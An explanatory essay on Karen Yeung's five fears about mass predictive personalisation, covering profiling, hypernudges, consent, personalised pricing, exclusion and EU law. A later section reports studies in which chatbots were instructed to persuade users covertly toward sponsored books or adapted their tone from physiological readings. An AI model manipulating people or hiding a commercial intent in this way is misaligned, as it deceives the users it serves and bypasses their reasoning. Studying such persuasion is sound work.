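# Karen Yeung's five fears about mass predictive personalisation

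## What is mass predictive personalisation, and what does Yeung fear from it?

Mass predictive personalisation means automatically tailoring services to each of a large number of people, based on what their data suggest they will want or do. For example, a video service may arrange its home screen differently for every viewer, and an online shop may show each visitor a different selection of goods, sometimes at different prices. The legal scholar Karen Yeung has asked how such services, which the firms that run them present as a convenience, might harm their users and society.

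Yeung has been Interdisciplinary Professorial Fellow in Law, Ethics and Informatics at the University of Birmingham since January 2018, working in both the law school and the School of Computer Science. According to her university profile, *Professor Karen Yeung*, she came to Britain from Australia as a Rhodes Scholar in 1993, taught at Oxford and King's College London, and studies how governments regulate new technologies and how technologies regulate people.

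Yeung (2018) published *Five fears about mass predictive personalisation in an age of surveillance capitalism* in an *International Data Privacy Law* special issue on consumers and consumer protection. Her purpose, which she calls "modest and limited", is to provoke discussion that will lead to deeper academic research, and to bring the subject to the attention of law-makers and regulators who could introduce safeguards. She draws on other people's studies, press reports of what firms were doing, and a good deal of her own reasoning about where those practices might lead. She reports no experiment or survey of her own.

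### Profiling and the barter for data

Personalisation depends on profiling, which means inferring a person's traits, tastes or likely behaviour from data about that person and about others. A firm tracks what people across a population do online, uses machine-learning software to find patterns in the records, and builds a profile of each person to predict what they will like or do. It then feeds each person's response back into the software, so that the predictions can improve without anyone rewriting the program. The predictions rely heavily on data about other people. A video service knows very little about a newcomer who has watched only two films, but if thousands of earlier viewers watched the same two and then chose a particular third, the service can reasonably guess that the newcomer will choose it too.

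Political campaigns use the same techniques. *Data Driven Personalisation and the Law A Primer* gives the example of Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which spent £2.7 million on targeted Facebook adverts before the 2016 referendum. A Canadian company, Aggregate AIQ, made 1,433 different adverts for it. The campaign aimed a message about Spanish bullfights at Facebook users whose profiles suggested they loved animals, and a message about an apparent EU threat to the "cuppa" at tea enthusiasts.

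Yeung describes profiling as capable of "highly accurate" predictions, though she cites no measurement of their accuracy. Elsewhere in the article she worries about people whom firms profile using wrong data. A system may predict well on average and badly for a particular person, so both can be true, but the problems are different. An accurate profile gives a firm power over the person it describes, while an inaccurate one may cause someone to miss an offer that would have suited them.

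Users get many of these services free of charge in exchange for their data, which they provide by agreeing to continuous monitoring of what they do online. Yeung calls this arrangement "barter". Charging nothing helps a new firm because people will try a free service before they know what it is worth to them.

Barter normally supposes that each side knows what it is handing over, but Yeung describes the flows of data as highly opaque to users. She quotes the Rathenau Institut, a Dutch research organisation, as saying that most people are not even aware of the surveillance. Later work on web tracking gives little reason to think that this has changed. *An Empirical Inquiry into Surveillance Capitalism* (2025) likens tracking to a one-way mirror, through which Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft learn about users while disclosing little or nothing about what they extract, where they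 store it or how they profit from it.

### What Yeung takes from Zuboff

Yeung takes the phrase "surveillance capitalism" from *Big other* (2015), an article by Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School. Zuboff uses it for an economy in which firms profit by collecting data on people's behaviour and using it to predict and influence them. Her much longer book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, appeared in 2019, the year after Yeung's article.

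In the 2015 article, Zuboff works from two papers by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. Varian had listed four uses for the records that computers now keep of every transaction: extracting and analysing data, writing new kinds of contract that rely on monitoring, personalising services, and running continuous experiments. Zuboff saw in the list a new way of making money. When people search, post, shop and move about, they leave traces that engineers call "data exhaust". Firms collect these traces automatically, and Zuboff calls the resulting stock of data "surveillance assets". Google uses its stock to predict which adverts will succeed with which people, and advertisers pay for the benefit. More users mean more exhaust, better predictions and more revenue, so investors often value a young company by how many users, or "eyeballs", it attracts rather than by its income.

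Companies of this kind need few workers. Zuboff compares the top three Silicon Valley companies of 2014, with revenues of $247 billion and 137,000 employees, to the three big Detroit carmakers of 1990, with revenues of $250 billion and 1.2 million employees. She argues that the carmakers had to give something back to the public because they depended on it for both workers and customers. In her view, Google depends on the public for neither, because its customers are advertisers. The figures support her point about workers better than her point about customers, because a search engine that people stopped using would have nothing to sell to advertisers.

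Yeung borrows Zuboff's description of the business, including its data assets, automation, opacity and reliance on users' attention. She leaves aside Zuboff's larger political claim, that a regime of total monitoring named "Big Other" is replacing contracts and the rule of law. The two scholars also disagree about barter. Zuboff denies that Google's free tools are one side of an exchange, and writes that critics might call surveillance assets stolen goods because they were "taken, not given". Her main example is Google Street View. Google photographed people's homes without asking, and some of its cars also gathered data from private wireless networks. Google eventually paid $7 million to settle a case that 38 American states had brought over the wireless data. This example suits Zuboff's argument better than most would, because the owner of a photographed house got nothing in particular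 in return, whereas a person who types a question into a search box gets an answer.

Varian says that he shares private information because he gets something in return, and Yeung's talk of barter is closer to his view than to Zuboff's. Zuboff cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 55% of American adults agreed that they were willing to share some information to use online services for free, while 91% agreed that consumers had lost control of their personal data. These results don't fully support either view. Yeung doesn't need to settle this dispute, because her fears mostly concern what firms do with profiles once they have them.

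### Five differences from mass production

Yeung compares mass predictive personalisation with factory production. Steam power let manufacturers produce identical goods in enormous numbers, and data analysis now lets firms provide differing services in enormous numbers. She then lists five differences between the two, all of which can be illustrated by comparing a DVD factory with a video streaming service.

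The factory makes an object, while the streaming company provides a service. Yeung adds that personalisation is spreading to goods as well, so this difference is one of emphasis. The streaming service is also tailored to each subscriber. Every copy of a DVD is the same, but two subscribers who open the app at the same moment see different films in a different order. Finally, a DVD buyer goes looking for a film, whereas the streaming company predicts what a subscriber will want and pushes it to her before she asks.

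The fourth difference is how the product changes. A manufacturer learns slowly, from sales figures or complaints, that buyers dislike a DVD. When a subscriber abandons a comedy after ten minutes, the streaming software can rearrange her screen at once, and she need not rate the film or even know that she has given an opinion. Finally, the DVD buyer is only a consumer, while the subscriber, according to Yeung, also supplies raw materials and labour. Her choices, and incidental traces such as when she paused and what she scrolled past, help the company train the software that will serve her and other subscribers.

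"Labour" is the most questionable word in the list. In *The Surveillance Business*, an essay on Zuboff's career, Lucas says it is muddled to think that posting on Facebook must be productive labour because it helps Mark Zuckerberg make money. Yeung's point doesn't depend on the word, since subscribers' behaviour improves the product whether or not watching a film counts as work, and subscribers have little say in what else the company does with the record of that behaviour.

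None of the five is entirely new on its own. A good bookseller tailors recommendations to a regular customer, anticipates what she will like and notices when she dislikes a suggestion. But no bookseller can do this for millions of people at once, revising every guess after every click, without any customer being able to see what the others are offered.

### The case for personalisation, and whom it serves

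Marketers began trying to divide customers into segments in the 1950s, and Yeung sees automatic personalisation as in many ways fulfilling that ambition. Proponents of personalisation talk of consumer "empowerment" and say it spares people irrelevant offers and saves them time and trouble. Social media companies promise a more "meaningful" experience. Some of this is plainly true for a subscriber choosing from several thousand films.

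Varian makes a bolder case, which Zuboff quotes to attack it. He suggests that we can predict what ordinary people will want by looking at what rich people have now. Rich people have personal assistants, and Google's digital assistant, which aims to answer questions before its user asks them, would give everyone something similar. If Varian is right, personalisation narrows a gap between rich and poor.

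Yeung does not deny that personalisation is convenient, but she asks who benefits from it. A firm that filters offers for its customers is also scoring those customers, and she accepts that those with high scores are likely to do well. She thinks it far from certain that consumers as a whole will do well, and she doubts that even those with high scores will in the long run.

A company's reason to treat some customers as worth less than others probably depends on its business, a distinction Yeung does not draw. A video service that charges every subscriber the same monthly fee has little reason to do so, and the benefits of personalisation are easiest to see in this kind of business. The dangers are easiest to see in a business like a shop or an insurer, which has more reason to rank its customers because some bring in much more money than others.

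### The five fears

Yeung puts three of her fears under the heading of unfair practices:

1. Firms that know a customer's tastes and weaknesses, while the customer knows almost nothing about how they operate, have more opportunity to exploit that customer, for instance through personalised pricing (charging people different prices for the same thing according to what the seller predicts each will pay).
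2. Firms can manipulate very large numbers of people subtly, by means of what Yeung had earlier named the "hypernudge", a form of influence that uses data to adapt continuously to each user.
3. Firms that score people will systematically pass over those whom they judge to be of low commercial value, and the people concerned will seldom find out.

The remaining two come under distributive justice, community and social solidarity:

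4. As this sorting accumulates over time, it is likely to entrench existing inequalities and make the distribution of goods and opportunities more unjust.
5. Services that cater constantly to each person's own tastes may encourage narcissism and weaken people's commitment to equality and to one another.

The fourth fear links the two groups, because exclusion leads to it when many sellers use the same lasting facts about people, such as income or neighbourhood, and so keep turning away the same people. The two groups also call for different evidence. A researcher with enough access could show that one shop had exploited one customer, but no single case could establish that a society had become more unequal or more narcissistic, let alone that personalisation was the cause.

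### Critics of the surveillance capitalism thesis

Critics have mostly targeted Zuboff's 2019 book. Lucas, crediting the writer Evgeny Morozov, argues that it is awkward to call data stolen, because one firm's copy deprives nobody else of theirs. He adds that advertising cannot drive capitalism as a whole, since other companies pay for it out of their own profits. The writer Cory Doctorow, in a thread that Boing Boing (2020) republished, denies that technology companies have built a "mind-control ray" and attributes their power to monopoly. The security specialist Bruce Schneier disagreed in part, blaming both surveillance and monopoly in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). *The Environmental Costs of Surveillance Capitalism* (2026) makes a different complaint, that the theory lacks direct empirical grounding in the industry's physical infrastructure.

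Yeung's fears depend far more on the practices of personalisation than on Zuboff's thesis. A subscription service without adverts can still profile its users, and one can object to a shop charging poorer customers more without deciding whether data is property. Lucas rejects much of Zuboff's economics but still asks whether rankings imposed by those able to conduct surveillance will silently reinforce social inequities, which is very nearly Yeung's fourth fear. He worries less about ordinary buying and selling, where people are formally free to walk away. One reply, found in Yeung's third fear, is that people cannot walk away from a decision not to make them an offer. The critics do challenge Yeung's second fear, manipulation. Doctorow's doubts about mind control count against it as well as against Zuboff, since both suppose that personalised influence is powerful.

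## What is a hypernudge, and does personalised influence manipulate people?

Yeung's second fear, manipulation, rests on an argument she made two years earlier. In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2016) argued that search engines, news feeds and recommendation systems all influence people through nudges, a fairly simple method even when the software behind it is complicated.

Yeung takes the term "nudge" from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They define a nudge as any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes their behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. They call the person who designs the setting the "choice architect". A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake is nudging customers. The cake is still there at the same price, but more customers will take the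 fruit, because people often take what they notice first. Nudges work through such mental shortcuts, which people use constantly and mostly without thinking.

### From the speed hump to Google Maps

Yeung's example of a fixed nudge is the speed hump. Drivers can still cross it fast if they accept the jolt and perhaps some damage to their cars. The hump is the same for everyone, so it slows an ambulance as well as a speeding motorist. Drivers can also ignore Google Maps, but if they miss a turn, it works out a new route from where they are.

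According to Yeung, software like this can keep adjusting a person's choices in three directions:

- **To the user's behaviour.** The software changes what it shows her in response to what she does and what is happening around her, as when a missed turn produces a new route.
- **Back to the designer.** The record of what she did goes to the choice architect, who can store it and reuse it for other purposes.
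- **To trends across the population.** The software also takes account of what everyone else is doing. If other drivers' movements reveal a traffic jam, it can direct her around it.

Yeung calls this kind of nudging "hypernudge". It also reaches far more people than a speed hump, which affects one or two vehicles at a time. Facebook, for example, can affect millions of users at once by changing how it ranks posts. Yeung cites a 2015 report that the average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day but looked at only 300, so the ranking largely determined which posts people saw.

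### The charge of manipulation

Yeung objects to hypernudging partly because of what companies may use it for. In one experiment, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether other people's emotions would affect what they posted. But she also objects to nudges with good purposes if they deliberately exploit mental shortcuts. She regards this as a form of deception because it bypasses the reasoning people could use to justify a decision to themselves. Hypernudges are also harder to detect than simple nudges, such as placing fruit in front of cake, because they operate inside complex software that companies usually protect as a trade secret.

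The charge is that choice architects secretly use people's mental shortcuts for their own ends. Google Maps does not fit this charge well, because the driver chose the destination and both she and the designer want her to get there quickly. A service can therefore have all the features of a hypernudge without manipulating anyone. Manipulation becomes a concern when the designer's aims differ from the user's and she cannot tell. Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, repeats a report that Google Maps deliberately sends some drivers on worse routes to collect data about poorly mapped roads. Those drivers would have no obvious way to find out.

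### Why Yeung thinks consent is not enough

Yeung rejects users' consent as a defence of these practices because most users never knew what they were agreeing to. Reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take an estimated 244 hours a year, according to one study she cites. Even someone who read them all would struggle to judge harms that build up from many small disclosures to hundreds of companies. A notice short enough not to overwhelm people would leave out what they needed to know. Companies also often cannot say in advance how they will use the data. Yeung thinks Facebook, for example, had probably not thought of its emotion experiment when the users involved accepted its terms.

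She adds that consent to data processing does not cover deception, which would need separate and specific consent. The cafeteria manager could put up a sign explaining that the healthy food is at the front to make customers more likely to choose it. Yeung accepts that this might remove the manipulation, especially if customers could eat somewhere else. But she expects the sign would also weaken the nudge, and quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens's remark that nudges "work best in the dark".

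Her hardest case is "digital gerrymandering", the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term for a platform using its data to influence how people vote. If Facebook told users that its news feed was designed to promote its commercial success, Yeung thinks this would be far too vague to authorise political manipulation. If it told them the feed would encourage them to favour the candidates Facebook favoured, anyone who read this and kept using Facebook might be said to have consented, but few people would read it, and many would find the service hard to give up. Yeung presents this as an extreme example of what a platform could do, and doesn't claim that Facebook has done it.

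She finds it harder to object to more ordinary practices, such as designing a feed to keep people logged in so that they see more adverts. She concedes that if a company discloses this and users agree, liberal political theory offers few further grounds for objecting. She therefore turns to scholars who argue that technology shapes people's wants and their sense of who they are, and she compares users' consent to that of a compulsive gambler. This is the weakest part of her argument, because she gives no evidence of how many users resemble gamblers, and the comparison could discredit almost any convenience people enjoy. Her point about unread notices is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on any theory of the self.

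### The tailor and the shopkeeper

In *Five fears*, Yeung also compares personalised services with the tailors of Savile Row, a London street famous for bespoke suits. A client chooses a tailor, checks his credentials and tells him what she wants, which may be unlike anything she has worn before or may be for somebody else. A personalised service offers what it predicts she will want, without being asked. Its owner decides what the software should aim for, and Yeung expects the owner to choose whatever makes the most money, which may not be good for the user in the long run.

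A tailor also wants to make money, and may talk a client into a more expensive cloth. The contrast with a tailor works best for feeds, recommendations and adverts. It works less well for a search engine, because someone who types in a query has asked for something, even if she hasn't said how she wants the results ranked.

Yeung considers the objection that sellers have always tried to influence customers, who are free to say no, and that shops have long known that a product's position affects its sales. She replies that data-driven systems are more powerful and "typically subliminal", because they intentionally exploit mental shortcuts and constantly adjust to each user.

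This reply partly fails. A supermarket that puts sweets by the till exploits a mental shortcut just as deliberately, and a row of recommended films is visible even if the reasons for recommending them are not. The remaining difference is one of degree. A shop has one layout for everybody, while an online service can learn which layout works best on each customer. This might make its influence much stronger, but Yeung gives no figures to show this.

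Her most alarming example, the Cambridge Analytica scandal, doesn't supply them. It involved allegations that campaigners had used data unlawfully taken from millions of Facebook profiles for microtargeting, the sending of different messages to small groups or individuals chosen by profiling. Yeung says only that this "may have perverted" the results of the 2016 American election and the Brexit referendum. The taking of the data and Vote Leave's spending on Facebook adverts show that some people expected microtargeting to work, but they don't show how many people changed their votes.

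### Mills's critique

Stuart Mills, an economist at the University of Leeds, argues that personalisation alone does not make a nudge a hypernudge. In one American study, researchers texted high-school students who were applying for government help with the cost of college. They told students who had not started the form to begin, told those who were halfway through to finish, and reminded those who had finished about additional documents. The messages were personalised, but they needed only a simple program and changed only periodically. Google Maps, by contrast, responds within moments to both the driver and the traffic. Mills therefore defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback".

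Mills also doubts that a speed hump is a nudge, because Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid, and ignoring a speed hump can damage the car. He still finds the example useful for showing what is new about hypernudges. The hump stops affecting a driver once she has crossed it, but if she ignores Google Maps, it keeps giving her new instructions until she follows one or turns it off. Turning it off is easy, but someone who wants to escape Facebook's feed must also give up the social side of Facebook. Mills calls this the burden of avoidance.

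He describes two other burdens on users. They may struggle to understand why they are seeing something when the software takes so many factors into account. They also have to put up with experiments, because the software learns by trying things out on them. TikTok, for example, sometimes shows people videos they may not like to learn more about them.

Mills's definition seems better than Yeung's because it doesn't assume that hypernudges are powerful. A system could nudge someone for years and have little effect on her. Mills also questions whether secrecy matters as much as Bovens thought. Several studies have found that ordinary nudges still work when people know about them, although he knew of no study that had tested this for hypernudges.

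### Which fears depend on hypernudging?

Yeung cites her hypernudge paper only in discussing the second fear, and the other fears mostly don't depend on the concept. Personalised pricing, her main example of exploitation, is not a nudge by the standard definition, because a different price changes the customer's economic incentives. A customer who pays more because a shop has guessed that she won't look elsewhere has lost money, whether or not the shop influenced her choice. But Yeung also worries about retailers who detect that someone is feeling low and choose that moment to make an offer. Timing an offer this way is a nudge, and it becomes a hypernudge if the software keeps adjusting its offers to the person's responses.

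Exclusion also differs from nudging, because it removes options while a nudge leaves them all open. Not showing someone an offer that she could still find by searching is a borderline case. The fear about inequality follows mainly from pricing and exclusion. The fear about narcissism requires only that services keep catering to personal tastes, and it could be justified even if they gave people exactly what they wanted. Evidence that personalised persuasion was weak would therefore seriously undermine only the fear of manipulation.

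### Does personalising a message make it more persuasive?

Experiments have shown that AI chatbots can change what people choose, but it is much less clear that personalisation helps them do this. To find out, researchers need to compare a personalised message with a good general one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies of AI persuasion have used the same message for everyone.

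Studies that compare tailored messages with general ones disagree. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals written by people and by language models. The appeals were general, tailored to the reader's demographic group, or tailored to the wrong group. Correctly tailored appeals raised more money than general ones in one of the paper's two studies, but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong group did worse than both other kinds, so a persuader with an inaccurate profile of the reader may do better with a general appeal.

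In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) cite other large studies in which microtargeting added little to a strong general message. This may be because tailoring a message to someone's age or opinions should not help unless they consider those things important, an idea that *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) takes from the researchers Teeny and Matz.

Wei and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to testing a hypernudge. They had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets each hold four conversations with a chatbot that argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the chatbot also received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupils after each turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. During the first half of the session, when participants did not know the chatbot was receiving these measurements, they rated its persuasiveness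 3.75 out of 7 on average when it had them and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole session, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

This was a small experiment, and it doesn't show that the measurements themselves made the difference. When the researchers withheld the measurements, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, so it may have seemed more persuasive simply because it was more assertive. Once participants knew about the sensing, the gap in ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, which was not statistically significant. But they always learned about it halfway through, so the gap may have shrunk because they were getting tired of the conversations.

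A much larger study tested hidden influence and disclosure, though not personalisation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote as "sponsored", using five different methods. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those guesses that were right, with people who noticed no bias scored as zero.

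| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By a persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a persuading chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

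Putting sponsored books near the top of the search results made little difference, since people chose them at close to the 20% rate expected by chance. Yet this is the kind of nudge that Yeung describes in search engines. Persuasion by a chatbot was far more effective, but arguing for a book is rather different from putting it at the top of a list. A single choice of book is also a poor test of software that can adjust to someone for months.

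The disclosure results support Yeung more. The warning and labels reduced the chatbot's success by a statistically insignificant 5.7 percentage points, so they gave people little protection. But the chatbot was also less persuasive when it had to hide its intent, and both findings count against the idea that influence works best when it is hidden.

Salvi and colleagues then let participants swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, this share fell by about five percentage points in the three groups that had talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and by 1.2 points in the search group. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. If a manipulated choice is one that people reject when they learn how they came to make it, there was little manipulation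 here. Yeung's standard is stricter, because she thinks it is wrong to bypass someone's reasoning, even if that person is happy with the result.

### What EU law prohibits

EU law already prohibits some forms of manipulation. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that existing consumer law often covers deceptive design, but that regulators have to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments and the practices have kept spreading. Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights, which campaigns for stronger rules.

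The Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that this ban applies only to platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. The Digital Services Act also restricts microtargeting by prohibiting platforms from using profiling to aim adverts at children, or from basing targeted adverts on sensitive data such as political opinions.

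Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Because the harm must be significant, the ban probably doesn't cover most of the shopping recommendations that worry Yeung.

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council had taken a position when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog described it the next day. The proposal would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with a website or app. It would also prohibit ten specific practices, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Such repeated attempts are a crude version of what Mills calls the burden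 of avoidance.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. This would help consumer law deal with feeds that keep people scrolling, which Yeung thought liberal theory could not condemn. But the proposal mostly requires companies to let users switch such features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt businesses and spoil the experience for consumers. Domínguez de Olazábal complains that people will still have to protect themselves, and Yeung makes the same complaint about notice and consent.

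The Commission's preferred option included a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on targeted advertising omits it. The ban would have addressed Yeung's second fear quite directly. Without it, a website can avoid all ten of the prohibited tricks and still show someone an advert because its software has inferred that they are lonely.

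## Who loses when prices, offers and adverts are personalised?

Yeung's first, third and fourth fears form a single argument about unequal treatment. Firms can charge some customers more and make no offer to others, and if the same people keep losing, society will become more unequal.

Yeung argues that buyers know little about the firms that profile them and cannot see each other's offers. In a shop, everyone finds the same price on the shelf, but an online customer sees only her own "digital shop front". Yeung compares this to "divide and conquer", because people who don't know they are paying different prices cannot get together to object.

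### When do personal prices hurt customers?

Suppose ten people want a product that costs nothing to make. Six will pay at most £60, and the other four will pay up to £100. If the seller has to charge everyone the same, the best price is £60, because ten sales bring in £600, while four sales at £100 bring in £400. A seller who knows each person's limit can charge six people £60 and four people £100, which raises £760. The extra £160 comes from the four, who each pay £40 more for the same product.

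Now suppose that only three people have a limit of £60 and seven will pay £100. The best single price is £100, which raises £700, and three people go without. With personal prices, the seller still charges the seven £100 but also sells to the other three at £60, so nobody faces a higher price. The three gain little, since each pays the most that the product is worth to her, though a real seller would sometimes guess too low and charge her less.

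Whether customers are hurt therefore depends partly on what the single price would have been. Yeung accepts that personalised pricing may not be exploitative in itself. She worries more about why some people seem willing to pay £100. One customer may be rich, while another may not know that a different shop charges £60.

Yeung calls the second kind of customer a "sleeper", a term from Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke's book *Virtual Competition*. Sleepers don't compare prices or switch to cheaper suppliers. Some are just lazy, and Yeung allows that one might regard them as "fair game". But she expects many to be poor, old, badly educated or without easy access to the internet. Their records make them look as if they don't mind paying more. A single price protects them, because a seller who raises it for everyone will lose the customers who do shop around. With personalised prices, the seller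 can charge sleepers more without losing those customers.

People who are rarely online see few personalised web prices, so their main risk is probably from contracts that renew automatically, such as insurance.

### An experiment with personal prices

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested personalised prices at ZipRecruiter, an American website that charges employers to find job applicants. In 2015 they randomly assigned 7,867 prospective customers, mostly small businesses, one of ten monthly prices between $19 and $399, when the usual price was $99. They then used details the businesses had given when registering, such as the job's location and benefits, to predict how each would respond to different prices.

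They calculated that the most profitable single price was $327. The most profitable personal prices ran from $126 to $6,292, but 63% of them were below $327. Compared with charging everyone $327, personal prices would raise revenue by 19% and reduce the customers' total surplus by 25%. (A customer's surplus is what the service is worth to it minus what it pays.) The businesses willing to pay most would bear the loss, and those offered lower prices tended to be smaller. ZipRecruiter's managers did not want to charge anyone more than $499. With that cap, the predicted loss of surplus fell to 2%, while predicted revenue was still 8% higher than with a single price.

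The mild resemblance to Robin Hood depends on comparing the personal prices with $327, which ZipRecruiter never charged. Every personal price was higher than the old $99. Dubé and Misra chose the higher benchmark because they expected a maturing company to find its most profitable price eventually. But ZipRecruiter settled on $249 for everyone, and compared with that, the capped personal prices would have reduced customers' surplus by 11%.

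A second experiment, on new customers, tested the predictions. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at the old price, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices. About four-fifths of the increase therefore came from charging everyone more, which required no profiling.

Privacy rules would not necessarily have helped these customers. In some of Dubé and Misra's simulations, customers did even worse when the seller had less information about them. But the customers were businesses, they had supplied the information themselves, and they were new, so the experiment could not show what happens to sleepers.

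### Loyal customers and the insurers

British insurance gives much better evidence about sleepers. In *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), four economists at the Financial Conduct Authority, describe how home and motor insurers used to raise the price each time a customer renewed. The Authority, which regulates insurers, banned this practice, known as "price walking". Its earlier investigation found that most insurers used complex techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch, and took this into account when setting prices. The regulator estimated that six million customers were paying high margins in 2018, according to the consultancy Oxera in *GI pricing practices market study*.

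Customers who paid high premiums were also less likely to understand insurance or know how renewing affected what they paid. This is very close to what Yeung feared, although customers who don't understand insurance aren't necessarily poor or old.

Since January 2022, insurers have not been allowed to charge a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one. On average, existing home insurance customers paid £95.38 more than new customers before the ban and £49.17 more after it. The regulator investigated insurers whose prices still seemed to rise the longer customers stayed, and generally attributed this to technical errors or legitimate differences.

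The motor insurance figures are harder to interpret, because long-standing customers tend to be safer and ought to pay less. New customers paid £20.76 more than existing ones before the ban and £109.19 more after it. Inflation was pushing up everyone's premiums, but new customers' rose by £111.14 and existing customers' by only £22.71. After allowing for inflation and other influences, Chan and colleagues estimate that the ban reduced motor premiums by an average of £6.63 a policy, but they found no statistically significant effect on home premiums.

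The ban seems to have changed who paid much more than it changed the average price. People who stayed with their insurer had been funding discounts for people who switched every year, and the regulator had warned that regular switchers might lose out. Yeung's fear was justified here, and a fairly simple rule reduced the problem without anyone inspecting the insurers' software.

### Different prices for the same eggs

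Proof of personalised pricing in ordinary shops is harder to find. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes tests of Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. Groundwork, a progressive advocacy group, worked with Consumer Reports and the journalists of More Perfect Union. In September 2025 they had 437 volunteers add the same groceries from the same shops to their Instacart baskets at the same time, and could use the results from 193 of the volunteers.

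In tests, Instacart showed different people different prices for 74% of the items, and the highest price for these items was on average 13% above the lowest. A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. But the shoppers' age, race, sex and income did not explain the differences, nor did how often they had used Instacart, where the researchers had asked. The tests therefore showed that Instacart was experimenting with prices, but not that it was personalising them.

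This also weakens the report's estimate that the differences could cost a family $1,200 a year. A family would lose that much only if it always got the most expensive basket, which is unlikely if Instacart was assigning prices at random. The experiments could still help sellers exploit customers later. Instacart's chief executive had told investors that its pricing software helped identify the products on which customers were most sensitive to price.

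Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart ended the programme on 22 December 2025, the same month the report came out. Yeung was right that isolated customers would struggle to notice such practices, since the volunteers had to compare screenshots to find this one. Once they had, public pressure quickly ended the programme.

### Which missing offers matter?

Yeung's third fear is about people who get no offer. She draws on the communication scholar Oscar Gandy, who in 1993 described a "panoptic sort", in which companies monitor, identify and classify people so they can pursue the profitable ones and ignore the rest. Gandy later warned that the same information could exclude people from jobs, insurance, housing, education and credit.

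Yeung explains why this is wrong by drawing on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that an autonomous person needs both the ability to plan her own life and an acceptable range of options. A firm that removes options can therefore reduce someone's autonomy without influencing any of her decisions.

Raz's test is whether a person still has enough good options, which makes the fear narrower than Yeung suggests. Someone who never hears about a sale on shoes can still buy good shoes, so her autonomy is not in much danger, even if she has a fair complaint about the price. Yeung herself noted in her hypernudge paper that liberals seldom object to reduced choice as such. By Raz's standard, the serious cases are mostly those on Gandy's list. Being turned down for every affordable mortgage, for example, can determine where someone lives and which jobs she can take.

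Not seeing a job advert is less serious than being rejected by an employer's software, because the person can still find the job and apply for it. Missing an advert matters more when people would not otherwise know that the opportunity exists. Yeung points out that people have very little chance to correct errors in the profile behind a decision, because they cannot see it.

### What the job advert study found

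Yeung's main example of hidden exclusion is a study of online adverts. In her account, it found that men saw adverts for high-paying jobs six times as often as women, because women had seldom held such jobs in the past and an algorithm had therefore classed them as "not interested".

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) used 1,000 automated browsers in place of human users. They set half to "male" and half to "female" on a Google page that lets people edit their advertising profiles. The browsers visited 100 employment websites and then recorded the adverts that Google showed them on the *Times of India* site. Adverts for a career coaching service that promised jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times in the male browsers and 318 times in the female browsers.

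The ratio is close to six, as Yeung says, but the adverts were for one company's coaching service, not for the jobs themselves. When the researchers repeated their main May 2014 experiment that July, the adverts had almost vanished. Only male browsers saw the remaining 48, too few for a statistically significant result.

Yeung gives a cause that is not in the paper. Datta and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them was responsible. The advertiser might have asked for men, or software might have learned that men were more likely to click. If the software was responsible, forbidding advertisers to target men would not solve the problem.

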